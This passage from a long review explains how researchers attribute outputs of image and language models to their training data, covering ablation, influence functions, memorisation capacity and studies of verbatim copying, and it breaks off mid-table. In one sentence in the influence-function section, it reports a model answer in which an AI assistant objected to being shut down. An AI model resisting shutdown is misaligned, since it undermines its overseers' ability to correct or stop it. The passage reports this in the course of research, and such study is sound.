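Another possible explanation is that a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST at random into 96 groups, so that each removal took about 1% of the data whatever the size of the training set. The radii still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. However, a larger random group is more representative of the whole dataset, so removing it would change even a simple average less. The experiment shows that the shrinking share is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that removing 1% of the images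 would have little effect if those images were all similar.

The decline also appeared in models that used text prompts or class labels, and when the small and large training sets received the same number of passes.

A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible with continuous pixel values, because any change to the model shifts them slightly. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4%) had a radius of zero. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* reports that this test divided the training digits into 190 random groups of about 316 each, so these 14 outputs would have been identical, pixel for pixel, whichever group was removed. The removals were also gentler than in the main experiments, because each component trained on only about a tenth of the data, and removing a group switched off about two of the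 20 components instead of half of them.

### When the nearest image is not the cause

Researchers can also use ablation to check attributions based on similarity. Dai and Gifford found the training image nearest to each generated picture, removed the unit that contained it, and generated the picture again. If the same training image or unit was still the nearest match, the resemblance could not have depended on the model having trained on it.

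They illustrate this with two generated artworks. The first came from the ensemble trained on 1,336 images, and its nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When they removed all of Campin's work, the ensemble produced a significantly different picture. The second came from the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, and its nearest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

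A nearest match can also change by accident, since any removal alters the model slightly. To correct for this, Dai and Gifford use two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that the match stays the same after the matched unit is gone, and p₂ the probability that it stays the same after the loss of a random other unit. The false attribution rate is

p₁ / p₂

with a maximum of 1. For example, if the match survives 54% of removals of the matched unit and 90% of random removals, the rate is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. The formula assumes that accidental changes are about equally likely whether or not the attribution is correct.

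The rate was higher for ensembles trained on more data. In the series trained on digits and on clothing, it rose almost steadily with training set size, although at different speeds. It rose for both pixel and semantic similarity, so using better features did not solve the problem.

An attribution counts as false if the picture's nearest match stays the same after the matched image is removed from the training data, even if the picture changes somewhat. The matched image may still have contributed to the picture, so the rate measures only how often training on that image was unnecessary for the resemblance.

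This rate is a better test of the nearest-neighbour interpretation than the radius. If the training set had no duplicates, a generator that returned whole training images would have a false attribution rate of zero. If the image it had returned were removed, it would return a different one, which would then be the nearest match. A high rate is therefore evidence against a lookup of whole images. A small radius is weaker evidence, because a lookup over a dense training set could replace the missing image with one that looked almost the same.

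### What a small radius can hide

An ensemble may depend less on individual images than a single model, because averaging smooths out each component model's peculiarities. With little training data, Dai and Gifford's ensembles produced blurrier pictures than single models trained on the same images, so averaging made a difference there. With more data, the blurriness disappeared and the ensembles compared better with single models on FID.

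Other features of the method could also make the radius too large. Switching off half the components changes the average even if the missing unit had no influence. It also changes the importance of other units. In the example with four components, removing A leaves two components that trained on F but only one that trained on B. The exact radius of an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to the radius of a single model, although there is stronger evidence for the downward trend.

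*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* also compares ablation with retraining in another experiment, on sets of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford listed the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image in 272 cases with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Both methods therefore overlap with visual similarity about equally often, but they may not identify the same images. The comparisons that involved retraining models without single images used at most 1,024 training images, far fewer than in the sets where attribution decay is most striking.

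The radius also cannot show how many training examples contributed to an output, because it is only the largest change caused by removing any single image. If removing one image changes a picture by 0.1 and no other removal has any effect, the radius is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if removing any one of a thousand images changes the picture by that much.

Duplicates cause a more serious problem. Suppose two people upload the same photograph, both copies enter the training set as separate units, and the model reproduces the photograph exactly. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the output may not change. The output would then have a radius of zero and count as unattributable, even though it is a copy.

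Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay occurs because the features that matter to a model are spread across many training examples, so others can make up for the loss of any one. They suggest that removing duplicates, which usually reduces copying, might make outputs easier to attribute.

Testing for such joint dependence requires removing several units together, which *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* lists as outside its analysis. This is not easy to do with the coded ensemble. In the example with four components, removing both A and F would switch off the entire ensemble. Removing A and B would leave only component 4, which never trained on D, so D would be unintentionally removed as well.

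### Choosing which images to remove together

There are far too many possible groups of 1,000 images to test each one. Researchers therefore use attribution methods to rank the training images by their estimated effect on a generated picture, then remove the highest-ranked images and retrain the model.

Many of these methods for diffusion models are influence functions. They treat the network's output as if it changed linearly with the parameters, then estimate how leaving out a training image would change the parameters and how this would change the picture. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, reduce the calculation to

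score(i) = E[(gᵀ G⁻¹ gᵢ)²]

where g describes how the denoiser's output for the generated picture responds to each parameter, and gᵢ describes the same for training image i. The matrix G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training set, and its inverse reduces the importance of parameter changes that affect many training images. E is an average over noise levels and noise patterns, which are the same for both images. A training image scores highly if the parameters that matter for it also matter for the picture.

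Earlier methods often estimated the change in the training loss instead. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue that this can miss large changes. If all the cats are removed from a training set of cats and dogs, the noise that once produced a cat may produce a dog, but the loss may hardly change. They tested this by removing 1,000 random images from a training set and regenerating 60 pictures. The size of the change in each picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the denoiser's output, but at only 0.257 with the change in the loss.

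Other methods use unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. *GUDA* (2026) does this in advance for whole groups of training images. It then compares a picture's likelihood under the original model and each adjusted one, using a lower bound on the log-probability. This resembles the leave-out score of van den Burg and Williams, but it applies to groups of training images and scores generated pictures. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) instead makes the model unlearn the generated picture and measures the effect on the training images. It found that some training images were influential for several outputs, so a high rank does not mean that an image is a specific source of one picture.

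The ranking can also depend on which feature of a picture one wants to explain. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) ranked the training images separately at each denoising step. In one example, with steps counted down from 1,000, the probability that the finished picture would show a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. Horses began to appear among the highest-ranked training images at about the same time. Some training images pushed the sampler towards the final picture at an early step and away from it at a later one.

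### Retraining without the highest-ranked images

Georgiev and colleagues tested their rankings on models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each of 50 partly denoised pictures per model, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-ranked training images and retrained the model. They used the retrained model for only 100 of the sampler's 1,000 steps, to isolate the part of the process that the ranking described. Removing the highest-ranked images changed the finished pictures more than removing the same number of visually similar images. On CIFAR-10, they also generated 60 pictures entirely with retrained models, from the same starting noise. The results suggested that the highest-ranked images affected the whole process.

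Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 images from training sets of 5,000. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, removing the images that their method ranked highest reduced the median semantic similarity between the original and new pictures to 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the method that Georgiev and colleagues had adapted. On paintings in two styles, the figures were 0.83 and 0.94, respectively. Because these removals took a fifth of the training data, Lin and colleagues also removed 1,000 images at random for comparison, which changed the pictures less.

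The experiments by Liu, Serrà and colleagues show the contrast with random removal most clearly. They generated 20 pictures, selected the highest-ranked 2% of training images for each, and retrained a model without any of them. They then measured how much the similarity between each original picture and its new version fell, averaged over four measures. The table gives the change in similarity, with the share of the training set removed in brackets.

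| Images removed | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about −2 to −3% (33%) | about −2 to −3% (33%) | about −2 to −3% (33%) |
| Most similar by CLIP features | −5.6% (26%) | −4.1% (21%) | −13.2% (29%) |
| Highest influence scores | −15.8% (31%) | −19.3% (29%) | −19.4% (32%) |

Removing a random third of the training set barely changed the generated pictures, but removing a slightly smaller, carefully chosen share visibly changed their composition, style or content. The lists of top-ranked images did not reveal this difference. For a generated picture of skateboarding, for example, every method's list contained skateboarding scenes. A plausible-looking list is therefore not good evidence that its images caused the output.

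These results are compatible with attribution decay because the retraining studies removed hundreds or thousands of images, while Dai and Gifford removed one unit at a time. The average of ones and zeros behaves the same way. If the training set grows tenfold, to 100 ones and 900 zeros, the largest effect of removing a single number falls from 0.009 to 0.0009, but removing all the ones still changes the average from 0.1 to 0. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, removing an entire class of digits, such as all the sevens, generally made that class rarer in the outputs, both with ablation and with retraining.

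None of these studies establishes the smallest number of images whose removal would change a picture. If removing 1,000 images changes it, the smallest number is at most 1,000, and a better ranking might find a smaller group. In the experiments of Liu, Serrà and colleagues, this limit is loose because each retrained model lacked the images selected for all 20 pictures. When they selected only 1% of the training set per picture, removing the selected images still changed the CIFAR-10 pictures more than random removal did, though less reliably than when they selected 2%.

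### How far the result extends

Dai and Gifford limit their conclusion to attribution to single images, people or artists, and say it does not rule out attribution to larger groups. They also note that their results describe average behaviour. A model trained on a very large dataset can still produce an attributable picture, and deployed models have occasionally produced near copies of training images.

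They still conclude that attribution to a single unit is practically impossible for contemporary diffusion models, some of which train on about a billion images. This is an extrapolation, since a billion is about 6,000 times the size of their largest training set. Their explanation would also apply to other kinds of model, because redundancy is a property of the data, but MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a news article about the study, describes the question as still open for large language models.

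Dai and Gifford suggest that a developer could keep generating pictures until one had a radius small enough to guarantee that it was unattributable. They note that this might help the developer answer a copyright infringement claim, which usually requires showing that the defendant had access to the work. But the guarantee covers only the removal of one unit at a time, so it would not rule out a copy of a photograph that appeared in several units. In the same article, the law professor James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. He expects attribution to fail for the models that matter, so courts would have to assess copying in other ways.

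Dai and Gifford also see attribution decay as a natural form of privacy, because a generated face often does not depend on any one person in the training data. But an average radius does not guarantee this for everyone in the dataset. The VAE treated one unusual digit as typical only after training on it, which shows how much a model can depend on a single example even when its overall losses look normal. Differential privacy protects more strongly by limiting how much any one example can change the probability of any result. Van den Burg and Williams point out that training with this guarantee also caps every example's memorisation score.

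## How many training texts stand behind a language model's output

A language model that only reproduced the next-token frequencies of its training text could not predict the next token after a prefix that never occurs there, and most long prefixes never do. If each token in a passage has ten plausible successors, there are 10²⁰ plausible passages of 20 tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion passages of that length, so it includes at most about one in 7 million of the plausible ones.

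Shortening the prefix makes a match more likely but discards information. Hundreds of words can follow "impact on the", and the right one depends on what the text is about. A useful model therefore has to treat different prefixes as alike. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal et al., 2019) gives the example of "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of". English speakers know that the same words can follow both, even if they can't name any of Dickens's books.

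### Nearest-neighbour matching for text

Khandelwal and colleagues built a language model that predicts partly by nearest-neighbour matching. Their kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours") adds a searchable datastore to an ordinary trained network. It works as follows:

1. Run the network over the training text. For every token, store the vector that the network computes from the preceding text, together with the token itself. For 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, this gives 103 million entries.
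2. For a new prefix, compute its vector q and find the 1,024 closest stored vectors kᵢ.
3. Give each neighbour a weight proportional to exp(−‖kᵢ − q‖²), and add up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token.
4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the network's own:

p(w) = λ·p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(w)

A λ of 0.25 worked best when the datastore and the test text came from the same source. The weights have the same form as those of the empirical optimal denoiser, but the distances are between learned vectors instead of raw data.

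Suppose "Dickens wrote" has three neighbours. Two, at squared distances 1 and 4, continue with "Bleak", and the third, at squared distance 2, continues with "Oliver". The lookup gives "Bleak" a probability of 0.74 and "Oliver" 0.26. If the network alone gives "Bleak" 0.10, the mixture gives "Bleak" 0.26.

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on held-out text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. (Weight perplexity uses the same mathematics to count training examples.) On held-out Wikipedia articles, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore held only the network's own training text. A larger datastore helped more. A network trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 with a datastore of three billion,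 while a network trained on all three billion reached 15.17 without the lookup.

The number of stored passages that contributed to a prediction varied greatly. In an article about a rugby tour, the word after "impact on the" was "development", to which the network alone gave a probability of 12.4%. Several stored prefixes ended in the same three words, but one about the same team received 99.8% of the weight. In a passage about a mushroom, the best match received only 3.1%. The weight perplexity is therefore about 1 for the rugby prediction. For the mushroom prediction it is at least 32, because it can't be lower than one divided by the largest weight.

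The lookup works because the network has learned which prefixes are alike. Matching words was not enough, since perplexity improved by only 0.2 when Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in a model that predicts from the last few words alone.

Memorising the training text in the network's parameters did not work as well as using the datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues retrained the network without dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. The training loss fell to zero, but the validation perplexity was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original network. Mixing the two networks lowered the original's perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for adding the datastore. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also found that an overfitted network helped very little.

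Researchers do not yet fully understand why searching text a model was trained on improves its predictions. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ruled out the explanation that the network's last layer cannot express the better predictions. They suggest that part of the reason is irrelevant detail in the training text. They fine-tuned models on sentences that named a villager, described them and then named their child. When the test sentences left out the description, the models often failed to predict the child's name, and searching the training text improved their predictions.

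Chiang and colleagues also replaced the datastore with a small network trained to predict the next token from the same vectors. On Wikipedia text, the network gave a little under half of the lookup's improvement with less than 4% of the storage. On the villagers, it did better than the lookup. So some of the benefit doesn't require keeping the examples.

### Better predictions without better writing

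Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), Wang, Song and colleagues had models continue passages with and without the lookup. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and 51% of the time preferred the one written without the lookup. Automatic measures showed no consistent improvement either.

The lookup raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases. Average perplexity still fell because large gains on those tokens outweighed small losses on the rest. But when a model writes a long text, the many small losses can cancel out the gains. Wang and colleagues also found that as the text grew longer, the lookup's predictions became uncertain faster than the network's, probably because the model's own writing is a less reliable query than human text.

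Retrieval also fails when an answer depends on several passages. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added datastores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lookup often helped slightly with tasks such as identifying a text's topic, but it generally made reasoning worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.8% to 13.5% even when the datastore consisted of mathematics textbooks.

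One question was which actor had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The relevant facts were in separate paragraphs, and the lookup returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* whether or not they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*. When Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, the score on a set of such multi-step questions rose from 25 to only 50 out of 100.

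These experiments show what nearest-neighbour matching can add to a language model, but ordinary models have no datastore. Anything they keep from their training text has to fit into their parameters.

### How much text the parameters can hold

To measure how much a model stores, one has to separate what it has kept from particular texts and what it has learned about language in general. A model that can do arithmetic may complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly without having memorised a sentence that contains the answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the source of the data. For a training text x, they estimate the memorised information as

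max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ r(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the text, and r(x) is the reference model's probability. The negative logarithm of a probability, to base 2, is the number of bits that an ideal compression program would need for the text. If the reference model needs 200 bits and the trained model only 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs 210, the estimate is zero. For ordinary text, the reference is a model trained on much more data.

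Morris and colleagues estimated the most a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity by only 9%. These capacity estimates are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

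At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a recent training set of 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. The model could therefore hold about 1/15,600 of that data. The fraction would be even smaller for plain text, because 7 terabytes is less than four bits per token, which is closer to the size of highly compressed text.

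At the same rate, the model could still hold nearly a billion tokens, enough for several thousand novels. The limit rules out a lookup over the whole training set, but the model could still store many particular books, especially if they occur many times. This limit holds only if a figure measured on models with up to 20 million parameters applies to a much larger one.

### When the training text exceeds the capacity

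Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with short passages of web text, after removing duplicates. Models memorised more as the training set grew, until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less. Their error on new text was highest near the point where they reached capacity, then dropped rapidly. This may be because a model with no room for individual passages has to store what they have in common.

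Researchers gave language models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models completed the rest exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage. With large ones, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages outside the training set. The models therefore completed the remaining passages because the text was predictable.

A model can also retain information about a passage without being able to recite it. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could identify training passages from the model's loss with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, although the model completed none of them exactly. They predict that this method would fail for the average passage in current models' much larger training sets, but this doesn't rule out memorisation of unusual or repeated texts.

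Capacity alone doesn't determine whether a model memorises before it generalises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long small transformers take to do each on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. They trained each model on half of the possible problems and counted the passes over the data before it solved 99% of the others. To measure memorisation, they replaced the answers with an equivalent amount of random data and counted the passes needed to fit 99% of it.

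Small models generalised as soon as they fitted the training problems, even when they had room to memorise all of them. Larger models often memorised the problems first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Memorisation became faster as models grew, while the time needed to generalise changed less. Delayed generalisation began at roughly the size where the two times were equal, though not exactly there. If f is the share of a model's capacity that the data would fill, memorisation took approximately

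12·e^(11.1f)

passes over the data. It therefore took about 3,100 passes when the data would fill half the capacity, and just under 200 when they would fill a quarter.

Song and Ye measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in their set-up, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant. Modular division also differs from most text in having an exact rule that a model can discover. But the experiment shows that a model with enough capacity to memorise its training set may still learn the rule first, just as diffusion models can produce good new images before they start copying.

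### Estimating the influence of one text

A capacity limit doesn't show how many texts contributed to a particular answer. In image models, researchers have tested this by removing examples and retraining. That would be far too expensive for each text in a large language model's training set, so they estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training text, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss on that text. The quantity being explained is f, usually the log-probability of an answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the parameters would change if the model trained on z again. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse reduces changes that would make the model worse on other texts. Multiplying by ∇f converts the change in the parameters into a change in f.

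The average of ten 1s and ninety 0s can be treated as a model with one parameter, θ = 0.1. With the loss ½(z − θ)², another 1 has a gradient of −0.9, and H is 1. If f is θ itself, the influence is 0.9. Dividing this by the 100 training examples gives a predicted rise in the average of 0.009 when the extra 1 is added. The actual rise is 0.0089.

H has one row and one column for each parameter in the network, so it is huge for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues developed an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They scaled the scores so that an influence of 1 means one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7.

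### Concentrated influence from many texts

Grosse and colleagues scanned millions of training passages for each answer. Among the 500 most influential, influence roughly followed a power law: each doubling of the influence threshold reduces the number of passages above it by about the same factor. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages (50,000 passages if five million are scanned) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

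For eight answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. If the influences add up, an answer containing 50 nats of information would need at least 50 passages, and probably hundreds. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many texts together.

However, a low score doesn't rule out copying. If a model has already learned a passage perfectly from a hundred copies, the gradient for another copy is close to zero, and so is its estimated influence. Duplicates cause the same problem for the counterfactual radius.

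Larger models depended less on wording shared between training passages and their answers. In one answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks the crew to stay.

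But even the largest model was sensitive to the order of phrases in its training text. A training passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. In the reverse order, its influence fell to almost zero. A model that had fully separated facts from their wording would not show this pattern.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They tested two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on 80 questions each. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

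| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues found solution steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in the data, but the documents containing them were not among the most influential. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did so. The same documents tended to be influential for slope questions with different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents usually changed from one question to the next.

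Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Still, in the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it, though they warn that the difference could be noise. For one question, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the subject.

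Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training set, so they may have missed the most influential documents. They think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the same ones influenced the answers to similar questions. If they are right, the models answered these mathematical questions using a method learned from documents that demonstrated it, rather than by looking up the answers.

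### How reliable the estimates are

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum and that small changes in the data have proportionate effects. Neither is generally true of large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a small dataset in which 8% of the examples were harmful, then looked for the example most responsible for a harmful answer. The best influence method chose a harmful example only 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a method that compared the model's internal vectors for the examples.

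Li and colleagues also question using parameter changes to explain behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmful data, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. However, this comparison uses only the total distance and ignores the direction of the change, which influence functions take into account.

These tests concern fine-tuning and don't include the approximation that Grosse and Ruis used. They also mostly assume that the examples responsible for an answer are those in the same category, which favours similarity measures. Ruis and colleagues had checked their own method by removing highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by a simpler gradient measure.

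Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This identified cases in which a model got something right only if it had been trained on those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

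The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France.

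The retraining also showed how hard it is to trace a fact to its sources. Sindlinger and colleagues tested 3,221 facts whose two relevant names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. Removing the sentences that contained both names, along with many that contained only one, reduced accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can sometimes produce a correct answer from related facts or from how common an answer is, rather than from a text that states it.

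The test used small models and one training run for each condition, but it supports using influence scores to identify what kinds of text helped a model. A high score for one text is still weak evidence that the model's answer came from it.

### Answers that nobody had written

Open problems that models have solved provide another kind of evidence, because there was no correct solution to copy. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

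Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 80 years, so the model cannot have retrieved the whole disproof from its training set. It may still have built the disproof entirely from known techniques, much as a diffusion model can build a new picture from patches of its training images.

But the parts of a proof have to fit together much more strictly than those of a picture. If a program chose each step correctly 90% of the time, it would get a 100-step proof right only about once in 38,000 attempts. A system that made many attempts and checked them could still succeed, so we can't tell from a finished proof how much came from the model's first predictions and how much from search, or how many texts contributed to each step. For the much simpler problem of calculating a slope, the influential documents explained the method without giving the answer, and the same could be true of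 techniques in research mathematics.

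## Verbatim copying by deployed models

A language model that can produce a new proof may also be able to reproduce most of a famous novel. Researchers measure copying in released models by prompting them and comparing the output with known or suspected training data. Published results range from almost no copying to nearly an entire book, depending on the model, the work, the prompts and the definition of a copy.

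### Stored copies and copies in the output

Some of these rates describe what a model has stored, and others describe what it outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann class memorisation as a back-end phenomenon, and regurgitation and extraction as front-end ones. If a chatbot answers a question about a news story by returning a newspaper's article word for word, it has regurgitated the article. If the user was trying to obtain the article, this is also extraction.

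A long copy of a text in a model's output is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text, provided the prompt did not supply it. But a model may have memorised text that it never returns. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores scans of whole books but never shows searchers some of the pages. Similarly, a filter can stop a chatbot from returning a text without removing the text from the model.

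A model can draw a recognisable subject without copying an existing picture. One person used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No existing picture showed that scene, so Cooper and Grimmelmann count the result as generalisation, although the resemblance to the film character could still matter in copyright law.

### The first counts for Stable Diffusion

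Two early studies looked for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator trained on captioned web images from the LAION collection. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues counted a picture as copied if it contained an object or background from a training image, allowing for small changes such as cropping. They generated pictures from 9,000 random LAION captions and compared them with 12 million training images using SSCD, the copy-detection network. About 170 pictures (1.88%) had a similarity above 0.5, and many of these contained copied material.

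This figure could be too low, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data. It could also be too high, because different pictures sometimes have similarities above 0.5. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt, but certain phrases led to copies of other images. One phrase common in advertisements for wall art produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

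Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter definition of copying that required a near copy of the whole image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical difference between the generated image and the training image could be at most 0.15. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. They found 94 training images that had been copied by this definition, and checking by eye brought the total to 109.

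They also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and looked for copies of the training images that were least like any others.

| Model | Training images tested | Images copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

Imagen copied duplicated images at about 70 times Stable Diffusion's rate, but some of that difference may arise because Imagen was tested only on its 1,000 most duplicated images. The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen copied more. Nasr and colleagues attribute the extra copying to Imagen's higher capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

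### The effect of duplicated images

Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images that Stable Diffusion matched closely had an average of 34.1 copies in the training data, compared with 11.6 for a random image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered occurred at least 100 times, but the researchers had deliberately searched among duplicates.

The formula for the optimal denoiser suggests why repetition matters. An image that occurs 100 times contributes 100 terms to the weighted average. If all its copies share a caption that few other images have, the average for that caption contains little else. The network also trains on the image more often.

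*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of Stable Diffusion's two billion training images were near duplicates. Heavy duplication is not sufficient for copying, as the paper notes, since Nasr and colleagues recovered only about one in 3,200 of the most duplicated images. It is not always necessary either, though the paper describes it as apparently so, because the three unusual images that Imagen copied each occurred only once in its training set.

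Duplication may also explain why a larger training set does not always mean less copying. Somepalli and colleagues generated 100,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than LAION, and found no significant copying. However, that model received only class labels, while Stable Diffusion received captions, which can identify an image much more precisely.

Removing duplicates from training data seems to reduce copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that copies of whole images are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. Its experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.0 therefore cover only partial copies, which reproduce part of a training image, such as its layout. Many previously identified examples of these no longer closely resembled the training image.

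### Newer measurements of image models

Much of the recent research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its training data are public and researchers already have a list of images it copies. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) removed duplicates and mismatched captions from this list, leaving 70 images that the model reproduces whole and 24 that it reproduces in part.

Majhi and Bagchi found that even the known cases are rarely close copies pixel by pixel. Of the 61 memorised images they examined, the model reproduced only five to within a quarter of the typical pixel distance between images. A much coarser comparison, using five numbers per image, matched 31 of the 61, but also 11 control images. They conclude that this model mostly memorises layouts. They do not report a total for Stable Diffusion because their count of copied images kept rising as they generated more samples.

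*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) audited two text-to-image models and found no credible copies. It flagged a generated picture if its similarity to a training image exceeded 99% of the similarities between independent human artworks in the same style. About 25 of each model's roughly 2,500 pictures would be expected to exceed this threshold by chance, but fewer did.

This is good evidence against frequent copying, but a sample of this size can easily miss rare copies. If one picture in 10,000 were a copy, a sample of 2,500 would contain none about 78% of the time. Nasr and colleagues needed about a million pictures from 16 small models to find copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 images.

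### Famous and obscure books in open-weight models

For text, researchers can calculate the probability of an exact copy without generating anything. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the book's next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if this product was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would return those exact 50 tokens at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

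This standard is demanding because even a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. In four books published after the Llama models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations met the standard.

The table shows how much of two novels was extractable at higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models. All three models were trained on a collection that includes both books.

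| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
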